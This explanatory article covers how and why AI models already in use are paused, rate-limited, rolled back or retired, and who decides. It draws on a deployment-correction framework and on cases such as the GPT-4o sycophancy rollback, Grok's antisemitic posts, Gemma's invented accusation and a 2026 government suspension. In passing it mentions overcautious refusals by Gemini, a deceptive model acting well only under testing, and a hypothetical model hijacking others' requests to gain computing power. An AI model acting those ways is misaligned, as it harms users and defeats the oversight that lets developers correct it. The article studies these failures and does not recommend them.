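# Why AI models are paused, rate-limited or withdrawn, and who decides

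## What can be done to an AI model already in use, and on what grounds?

The company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually keeps control of it even after millions of people have started to use it. That company is usually also the model's developer, meaning it trained the model. Developers routinely cap the number of questions a user may ask in an hour, switch off features that malfunction, restore earlier versions and retire old models when newer ones arrive. Occasionally a model becomes unavailable to everyone at once, as two models from the American company Anthropic did in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

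AI models are paused, rate-limited or withdrawn for reasons ranging from software bugs and chip shortages to the fear that somebody will use a model to break into computer networks or design a virus. The decision may lie with an engineering team, a chief executive, a ministry, a regulator or a court.

### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, take up about 61 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

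Most of the best-known models are hosted, which means that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's, and users never receive them. A person types into an app, or a programmer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to call on another. The request travels to a data centre, where a load balancer picks a machine that holds a copy of the weights. That machine computes an answer and sends it back. *DLB* (2026) describes one such load balancer at Google, which has been in service since November 2024 and distributes millions of requests per second across the company's data centres.

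*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses twelve months of traffic at an unnamed hosting company, which handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. The company logged the time of each request, the user, the model, the endpoint (the address the request was sent to) and the machine that answered. An operator that can record these details can also use them to refuse one user, slow down one endpoint, or attach a model's name to a different set of weights. Nobody has to install anything, so the change takes effect with the next request. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing both models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

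Changes to a model can reach users at different times when several cloud companies serve it. When Anthropic updated a biology filter on 6 August 2026, its own apps and developer platform got the new version first, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were due to get it later.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges models on a scale that runs from complete secrecy, through apps and APIs, to publication of weights, data and code. Whether a developer can later withdraw a model depends on whether people can download it. Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a model's host can do: monitor use, impose rate limits, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.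 The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that it could neither add protections after release nor "revoke access".

A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights, can delete its copy of a model, which will deter casual users but won't affect copies people have already downloaded. The developer also loses track of how those copies are used because it cannot trace an incident to a particular user, a point the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. The developer can at any time shut down a hosted version it still runs, but the other copies keep working. Nearly every measure other than persuasion therefore requires the model to be hosted.

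### The measures, from mildest to most severe

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses the term "deployment correction" for any change a developer makes to access to a model or its behaviour after release to reduce a risk. Developers also make most of the same kinds of change for commercial reasons.

The mildest measure is to suspend a single customer's account. That customer can't log in or gets an error from the API, while everyone else's service is unaffected. The developer can lift the block by deleting an entry from a list. Developers can also block whole countries, as OpenAI once did with Italy, or cut off everyone except an allowlist of essential customers, such as emergency services.

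A rate limit caps how much a user may ask of a model in a given time. Users who reach it see a message telling them to come back in a few hours, and the developer can lift the limit by changing a number. Rate limits mostly ration computing power. They can also serve safety by restricting software agents, programs in which a model works through a long task on its own, because these need a great many calls to the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that makes such agents practical for the first time by raising its hourly limit. Journalists then discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores the old limit for all but its safety-critical customers.

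Disabling one capability is more intrusive, though the rest of the model keeps running. Users who try the disabled feature get a refusal or find its button missing. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating any images of people after it produced historically absurd pictures of the American Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. Turning such a feature back on is technically trivial, but Google first needed a version it could defend, which took months according to Information Matters' *Ship It Then Apologize* (2026).

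A developer can pass a request to an older model instead of refusing it. Anthropic built this into Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. At launch, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the share of affected sessions below 5%. The user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and can switch back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. For programmers who use the API, a flagged request stops unless they have configured a substitute model.

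Staged release limits use in much the same way, but at the start of a model's life. The developer gives access first to selected users and only later to others. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. People outside the group see only that the model is unavailable to them. A developer can expand or restrict access at will.

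A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. Users notice a change of tone or ability and perhaps little else. Undoing a rollback tends to take longer than the rollback itself, because the developer has to finish a repaired version first. The earlier version may have the same fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once. Software that customers built around the newer model can also break, for instance when it sends documents too long for the older one.

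A suspension temporarily cuts off everyone's access to a model. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* recounts that in June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful call to Fable 5 and then got a 404 ("not found") error. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, told its customers that it did not know if or when access would return. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries. The weights stay on the servers during a suspension, so restoring service mainly requires permission. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and the other suspended model.

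Retirement is the planned end of a model's service. It is meant to be more final than suspension, but customers are given a date and the name of a replacement. Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, lists 11 December 2026 as the end of pay-per-use access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Under Databricks' *Retired models policy*, when a partner gives less than 30 days' notice, the company may redirect requests to the replacement for the remaining days if the price is the same and the new model is compatible. After that, queries fail. A developer can still bring back a retired model unless it has destroyed the weights.

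None of these measures can undo what a model has already done. If a model has given someone the design of a pathogen and that person has passed it on, closing the account only stops further requests. O'Brien and colleagues give this as their main reason for wanting some filters to act automatically, before the text reaches the user.

### A plan for the day something goes wrong

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams, then at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published a framework for what a company should do once a dangerous model has been released. They found very little public work on the subject, and theirs appears to be the first systematic account. Most attention had gone to testing before release, which they argue will always miss something because the methods are young and the range of possible uses is too wide to cover. Some failures appear only when a model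 interacts with real attackers or other software, and a deceptive model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. A model can also become more capable after release with no change to its weights, once users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

A company can restrict who uses a deployed model, limit how often they use it, restrict its capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses (such as high-stakes applications), or shut it down. Shutting it down can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, or forbidding its return until independent reviewers approve. A company can combine these measures. For example, it could remove a feature for most users but let an outside auditor keep full access.

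The four-stage procedure for using the toolkit comes from computer security, in particular the incident-handling guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

1. In preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, writes down who may decide what, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose work cannot stop. One sample threshold is evidence that somebody is using the model to design a new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and give everyone else the previous generation.
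2. In monitoring and analysis, it watches inputs and outputs, repeats its tests on updated versions, and collects reports from users and the press. Staff sort the alarms into real incidents, authorised tests and false alarms.
3. In execution, it alerts the government and other companies, judges how severe the incident is, contains the damage, and then looks for the root cause.
4. In recovery, it decides whether the model may return, ideally after outside testing. It informs and perhaps compensates customers, and reviews why the earlier stages missed the problem.

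The three researchers leave each company to decide who has authority to shut a model down, and describe some examples they could borrow from. One is Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. In their most elaborate hypothetical scenario, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. When complaints pass a limit of 3%, the API automatically closes to all but essential users, who keep receiving nonsense. It is about five in the morning and the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The scenario shows that companies need to give permission in advance to someone who will be awake.

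All of this depends on their first recommendation, that developers keep control over access to their models. A developer that lets a partner company hold the weights should require that partner by contract to follow its decisions. They consider their own measures "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. As a partial remedy, an appendix suggests that cloud companies could help detect harmful deployments and switch them off, since most large-scale use of any model runs on rented machines.

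The framework offers no evidence that a company which followed it would do better, and little such evidence existed in 2023. The three researchers openly acknowledge the incentives against following it. A company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a monitoring team that gets too many false alarms starts to ignore them. Later events exposed another limitation. In all three of the researchers' worked cases, the company decides and notifies the government, but in June 2026 the government decided and notified the company.

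Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024), a short summary of the original, listed what was still missing, including a standard industry procedure and secure lines for reporting incidents. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, made the toolkit part of a wider defence with several layers. By March 2025, companies had included related commitments in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a comparison of these policies by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared components. Under these conditions, a company commits to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready.

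Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the details of its use are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In China, existing rules concentrate on assessment before release and reporting afterwards, so Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) that developers commit to emergency measures in advance. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum proposal, advises staff to secure logs and model versions before anyone settles on an explanation.

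### Seven grounds

A ground is the reason someone gives for limiting or withdrawing a model. The closest academic parallel to a list of grounds is *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems of all kinds, including many that never reached a user. Chappidi and Singh reviewed some 160 sources and identified six groups of factors: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, difficulties in development, the organisation's internal dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. They also compared real cases and found that many of the reasons had little to do with ethics. The same is true of deployed models, where common grounds include a shortage of chips and the release of a successor. For models already in use, a list of grounds tied more closely to the evidence and the decision is more practical.

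| Ground | Usual evidence | Usual measure | Usual decider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Error reports, accuracy figures | Rollback, or disabling the feature | Engineering or product team | OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, offline for low accuracy |
| False statements | Examples that users publish | Withdrawal, or disabling the feature | Developer's management | Meta's science model Galactica, gone after three days in 2022 |
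| Harmful behaviour | Transcripts, complaints, internal review | Rollback or withdrawal | Developer's management | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, gone after 16 hours in 2016 |
| Expected danger or misuse | Capability tests, attempts to defeat safeguards | Staged release, blocked topics | Developer's leadership and safety staff | Biology questions on Fable 5 |
| Lack of capacity | Demand compared with available chips | Rate limits, staged release | Developer's product and operations staff | Fable 5 for subscribers |
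| Replacement by a newer model | Usage and running costs | Retirement with notice | Developer, then its resellers | GPT-5 on Databricks |
| Legal order | The order itself, with or without reasons | Suspension, blocking of a country | Ministry, regulator or court | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

### Why cases resist sorting

The last row, a legal order, explains why a company acted, but whoever issued the order also had a ground, usually one from the rows above. The June 2026 order cited national security and, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. The company understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. On that reading, the order rested on expected misuse. Classifying the case only as a "legal order" would record who had the power to act but leave out what was in dispute.

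A company's stated reason may also differ from its real one. Outsiders seldom see the internal discussion, and a company has reason to cite caution rather than a shortage of servers, because caution sounds better. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research centre GovAI, illustrates how hard it is to identify the real reason. It covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found 68 cases in which a model came late or not at all to the European Union or Britain. It attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation, and nine to causes such as computing power, language support or a product that was not ready. The study calls the attribution to regulation tentative, because its researchers had to infer the causes from public sources.

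Several grounds can also apply at once. Anthropic blocked some topics in Fable 5 because of the expected danger, and released the model to subscribers in stages because it could not predict demand. It stated both reasons, but if it had given only one, a user who could not get an answer would not have known which reason applied. Google's trouble with pictures of people could be classed as a technical fault, false statements or harmful behaviour, depending on whether one considers the cause, the content or the offence.

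The most consequential distinction is between observed and expected harm. Tay's insults and GPT-4o's flattery were already public when the companies acted, whereas expected harm rests on a forecast. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", as it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Part of its evidence was a test in which models of this class predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models did. The test is good evidence of that ability, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to use the ability for harm or whether the filter would stop them.

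O'Brien and colleagues' measures apply to incidents and also to "significant potential for such incidents". Acting on potential alone seems right for the gravest dangers, such as an epidemic, because waiting for proof would mean letting the harm happen. But it makes the decision hard to check afterwards. If nothing bad happens, the measure may have worked or the danger may never have existed. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which nobody can rely on a model if too little evidence is enough to suspend it, but a dangerous model stays online too long if the standard is too strict.

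Someone who demonstrates a jailbreak has observed the safeguards fail, but any harm that might follow is still a prediction. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That argument settles the matter for critics who would wait for harm before acting, but it is irrelevant to those who think a broken safeguard is reason enough.

Cases as different as Tay and Fable 5 can be compared by asking what was wrong, what measure followed, who decided, and what, if anything, brought the model back. The first question has to cover whether the harm was observed or expected. The last gets the least attention, and O'Brien and colleagues left the conditions for a model's return as an open research question, but it is often the most revealing. If a model returns when new servers arrive, the problem was probably a lack of capacity, even if the announcement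 gave another reason. A model that returns unchanged after a negotiation leaves some doubt about how serious the original problem was.

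## When is a model pulled because it is faulty or states falsehoods?

A deployed model can give bad answers because the software that runs it has a bug, or because the model itself produces made-up information, which researchers call hallucination. Engineers can usually find and reverse a bug while the model stays available. Nobody knows how to eliminate hallucination entirely, and every leading model still hallucinates to some degree. A company that pulls a product for stating falsehoods has therefore judged that product's errors unacceptable, even though it tolerates such errors in other products.

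### Bugs in the serving software

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random from the more likely ones. Other software chooses which machine runs the model and how much of the conversation the model receives. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a bad answer even if the model's weights are fine.

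In September 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of such a failure, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traces a month of complaints about Claude to three overlapping bugs.

The earliest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first, this affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

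On 25 August a configuration error began to corrupt output on one type of chip. Users who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The last bug involved how the models pick the most probable token. Anthropic's models are too large for a single chip, so many chips share the calculation, and some steps ran at a different numerical precision from others. Those steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes vanished from the list. Engineers patched around the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, thought they had fixed the cause, and removed the patch. The patch had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt might work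 once and fail the next time.

Anthropic reversed the configuration error on 2 September. It deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished extending it to all of its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September. It undid the rewritten code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic rolled back serving code but didn't take any model offline.

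The routing error went unrepaired for a month. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a load-balancing change made that day. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that the company had previously reported a much shorter fault, in which bugs in serving affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

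Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, also attributes the problems to three changes, this time in the software around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits, weaker answers |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
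| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief internally for weeks and found no problem. It found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. On 23 April the company reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had by then gone on for about two months, and concluded that they were well founded but that the models were not to blame.

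### Why users suspected throttling

Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. The company denied this in 2025, saying it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and made a similar denial in 2026.

The suspicion was reasonable because AI companies openly ration their models with rate limits when chips are short, and slightly worse answers would be a form of rationing that customers couldn't see. The Decoder reported the 2026 complaints alongside an industry-wide shortage of computing power that was causing outages and price rises. The symptoms also fitted, since quality came and went, and Claude failed for some users while working normally for others. In 2026 the deletion bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, so they got fewer answers as well as worse ones.

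Anthropic's explanation for 2025 is convincing, since putting Thai characters into an English sentence saves no computing power. The 2026 case is less clear-cut. Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, so users who thought Claude had been turned down were partly right. It wanted to shorten waits that were long enough to make the program seem frozen, and medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. But this was hardly secret throttling, since Anthropic announced the change inside the program and let people switch back.

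Outsiders can settle such disputes only for open-weight models, because they can run a clean copy and compare it with the service. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and the companies hosting them, compares hosted versions of six such models with copies the firm runs itself. Of 103 hosted versions, 24 scored significantly below the firm's own copy. Some hosts compress the weights or cap the length of answers to gain speed and cut costs, and some have bugs. Some hosts therefore do make the kind of deliberate trade-offs users suspected, although the comparison doesn't cover Claude.

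### Products pulled for falsehoods

Language models hallucinate because they produce text that resembles their training data, and a plausible falsehood can resemble that data as closely as a fact does. The company usually has no earlier, truthful version to restore. It can train the model to answer "I don't know" more often, but otherwise it has to tolerate the errors or restrict the product.

Meta closed its public demonstration of Galactica, a model it had trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopaedias, on 17 November 2022, two days after opening it. Meta had promoted the model as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia-style articles. Scientists soon posted examples of its output, including invented papers, some attributed to real researchers, and a confidently worded article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent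 Systems reported that the answers he got were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Researchers could still download the weights after the demonstration closed.

Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on 22 February 2024 because of a different kind of fault. The company's own adjustments had led the model to produce historically inaccurate pictures. The next day, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that his teams had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become overcautious and refused harmless requests. Google could correct both problems, and it began restoring the feature in late August with a newer image model, starting with paying customers.

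Apple's case involved a feature that summarized iPhone notifications. In December 2024 it produced an alert, under the BBC's logo, falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another alert announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final he hadn't yet played, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Willison (2024) relayed an example in which the feature turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

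The BBC complained in December, but Apple didn't reply until January, when it promised to label the summaries more clearly. Publishers and press groups found that inadequate. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that in mid-January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps and kept them, in italics, for others. Apple made the change through a software update, though Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model on the phone. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, a standard no existing language model could meet. Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025 with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

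The most abrupt removal was of Gemma, a family of open-weight models that Google also offered in AI Studio, its website for developers. When asked whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct and dated it to a 1987 election campaign, although her campaign was in 1998. The links it gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles, Blackburn wrote in a letter quoted in BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. She published the letter on 31 October 2025, and Google announced within hours that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

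Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still use the model through the API. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could also keep using them. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), which announced a second letter in November, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office put the downloads at more than 200 million and complained that nobody had contained the model. The complaint is right, since the removal ended access through only one website.

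Her other main argument is weaker. By her account, Google had called hallucination unavoidable in language models, and she answered that its flagship Gemini model did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. That shows Google could have released Gemma with better protection against such questions, but not that it can stop a model from inventing things in general. Blackburn drew the broader conclusion anyway and told the company to "shut your AI models down completely until you can control them".

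### Models that guess and stay on sale

Stating falsehoods is not enough on its own to get a model withdrawn, since most models available in the autumn of 2026 did so. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that rewards models for declining when they don't have the answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know.

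In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Each rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, which is under 5% of the whole test.

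No developer withdrew a model over these results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra even though it guessed more often, 59% of the time against 50%. It came second in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Customers evidently weigh hallucination against everything else a model can do. Models have also become more knowledgeable. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test a year earlier, even the best model gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

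A fixed limit on errors would be hard to apply because the error rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the company had changed the figure to 2% the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had corrected its figures to reflect the performance customers would get. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the same model on its own, much harder test.

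### What makes an error intolerable

The four products that companies did pull have less in common than one might expect.

| Product | Who was wronged | Who complained | Offered as factual? | What remained available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Researchers named on invented papers | Scientists online | Yes | The weights |
| Gemini's images of people | No particular person | Users and commentators | Not explicitly | The rest of Gemini |
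| Apple's news summaries | Mangione, the BBC and others | The BBC and press groups | Yes | The original headlines |
| Gemma in AI Studio | Senator Blackburn | Senator Blackburn | No, according to Google | Gemma through the API, and Gemini |

An error with a named victim is easy to understand and hard to defend, but the Gemini pictures wronged nobody in particular. Claiming to be factual clearly hurt Galactica and Apple, whose alerts appeared beside the logos of news organisations, but such a claim can't explain why Gemma was pulled.

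A complainant's power seems to affect mainly how quickly the company acts. Blackburn got her result within hours of publishing her letter, while the BBC, also powerful, waited about a month. But Blackburn had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false child-abuse allegations that Gemma had made against her and the activist Robby Starbuck, and the model was still in AI Studio when she wrote. The scientists who got Galactica withdrawn held no office, but Meta had built the model for scientists.

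In all four cases, the company lost only a demonstration, an optional feature or one of several ways to reach a model, and users had alternatives. Four cases chosen because they ended in removal can't prove that the small loss was decisive, and most of the many complaints that didn't lead to a removal leave no record. But the size of the loss would also explain why the leading chat models stay available. A company that withdrew its main model for hallucinating would have to offer customers another, and its previous one may be worse. In September 2026, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so a rollback from GPT-6 Astra would have nearly doubled the rate of guessing.

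## When is a model pulled because it behaves harmfully?

Restoring an older version works better when the fault is new. When an update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter users, OpenAI could roll it back because the previous version was more balanced. Other companies whose models misbehaved had no such version, and they closed a public channel, barred an age group or stopped a set of tests instead.

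### The GPT-4o update

By the end of April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involves a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the trained model behaves.

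The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The data are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its post describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

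Besides complimenting people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a risk to mental health.

OpenAI's checks before launch had missed this. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, and here the person at risk was an ordinary user with a problem. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked the new version. But the test counted thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns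 of use, so it largely measured the same approval that the training had just rewarded, and a flattering model ought to do well on it.

Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk that staff had been discussing for a while. OpenAI released the model despite their unease because its numbers were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since a company that stopped whenever testers felt vaguely uneasy would release very little. But the numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because none of them could have revealed sycophancy.

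The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. The company had not notified users of the update because it had expected the effects to be subtle.

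OpenAI then changed its launch process. Problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. This is the most important change because it covers the choice OpenAI had got wrong. The company also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even small updates, and planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows a blocking rule, because blocked launches usually don't become public, although OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 did. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in service and retired it later.

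### Grok's public replies

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter after 16 hours because users had got it to post racist insults. In July 2025, a faulty update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also ran for 16 hours before the company intervened.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. On 8 July it published a series of antisemitic comments, some praising Hitler. xAI said the same day that it was deleting the posts and had begun to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The company credited X's users with helping it find the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That evening it temporarily disabled Grok's replies on X but left the model running. People could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s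 xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI launched the next version, Grok 4, within days.

xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using, as xAI explained in the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones, and echo them. The company deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

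This explanation is probably incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had openly instructed Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company had therefore been pushing Grok in this direction before the update it blamed. Musk also gave other causes. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes him as saying three days later that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. If he was right, the model still had the tendency after xAI deleted the instructions that triggered it.

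xAI made these changes under public pressure alone, whereas regulators in several countries stepped in over the images Grok produced in January 2026.

### Character.AI and the under-18s

Character.AI runs a service on which people create and talk to artificial characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters. Several lawsuits had by then accused the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), and lawmakers were also pressing it. No court or regulator had ordered the ban. Adults kept their access, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company can identify users under 18.

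The complaint against Character.AI concerned the product's central activity, long and personal conversation with an invented character, rather than a bad update, so there was no harmless earlier version to bring back. The ban took effect on 25 November, 27 days after the announcement, and until then the company limited how long minors could chat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes a limit of two hours a day for teenagers.

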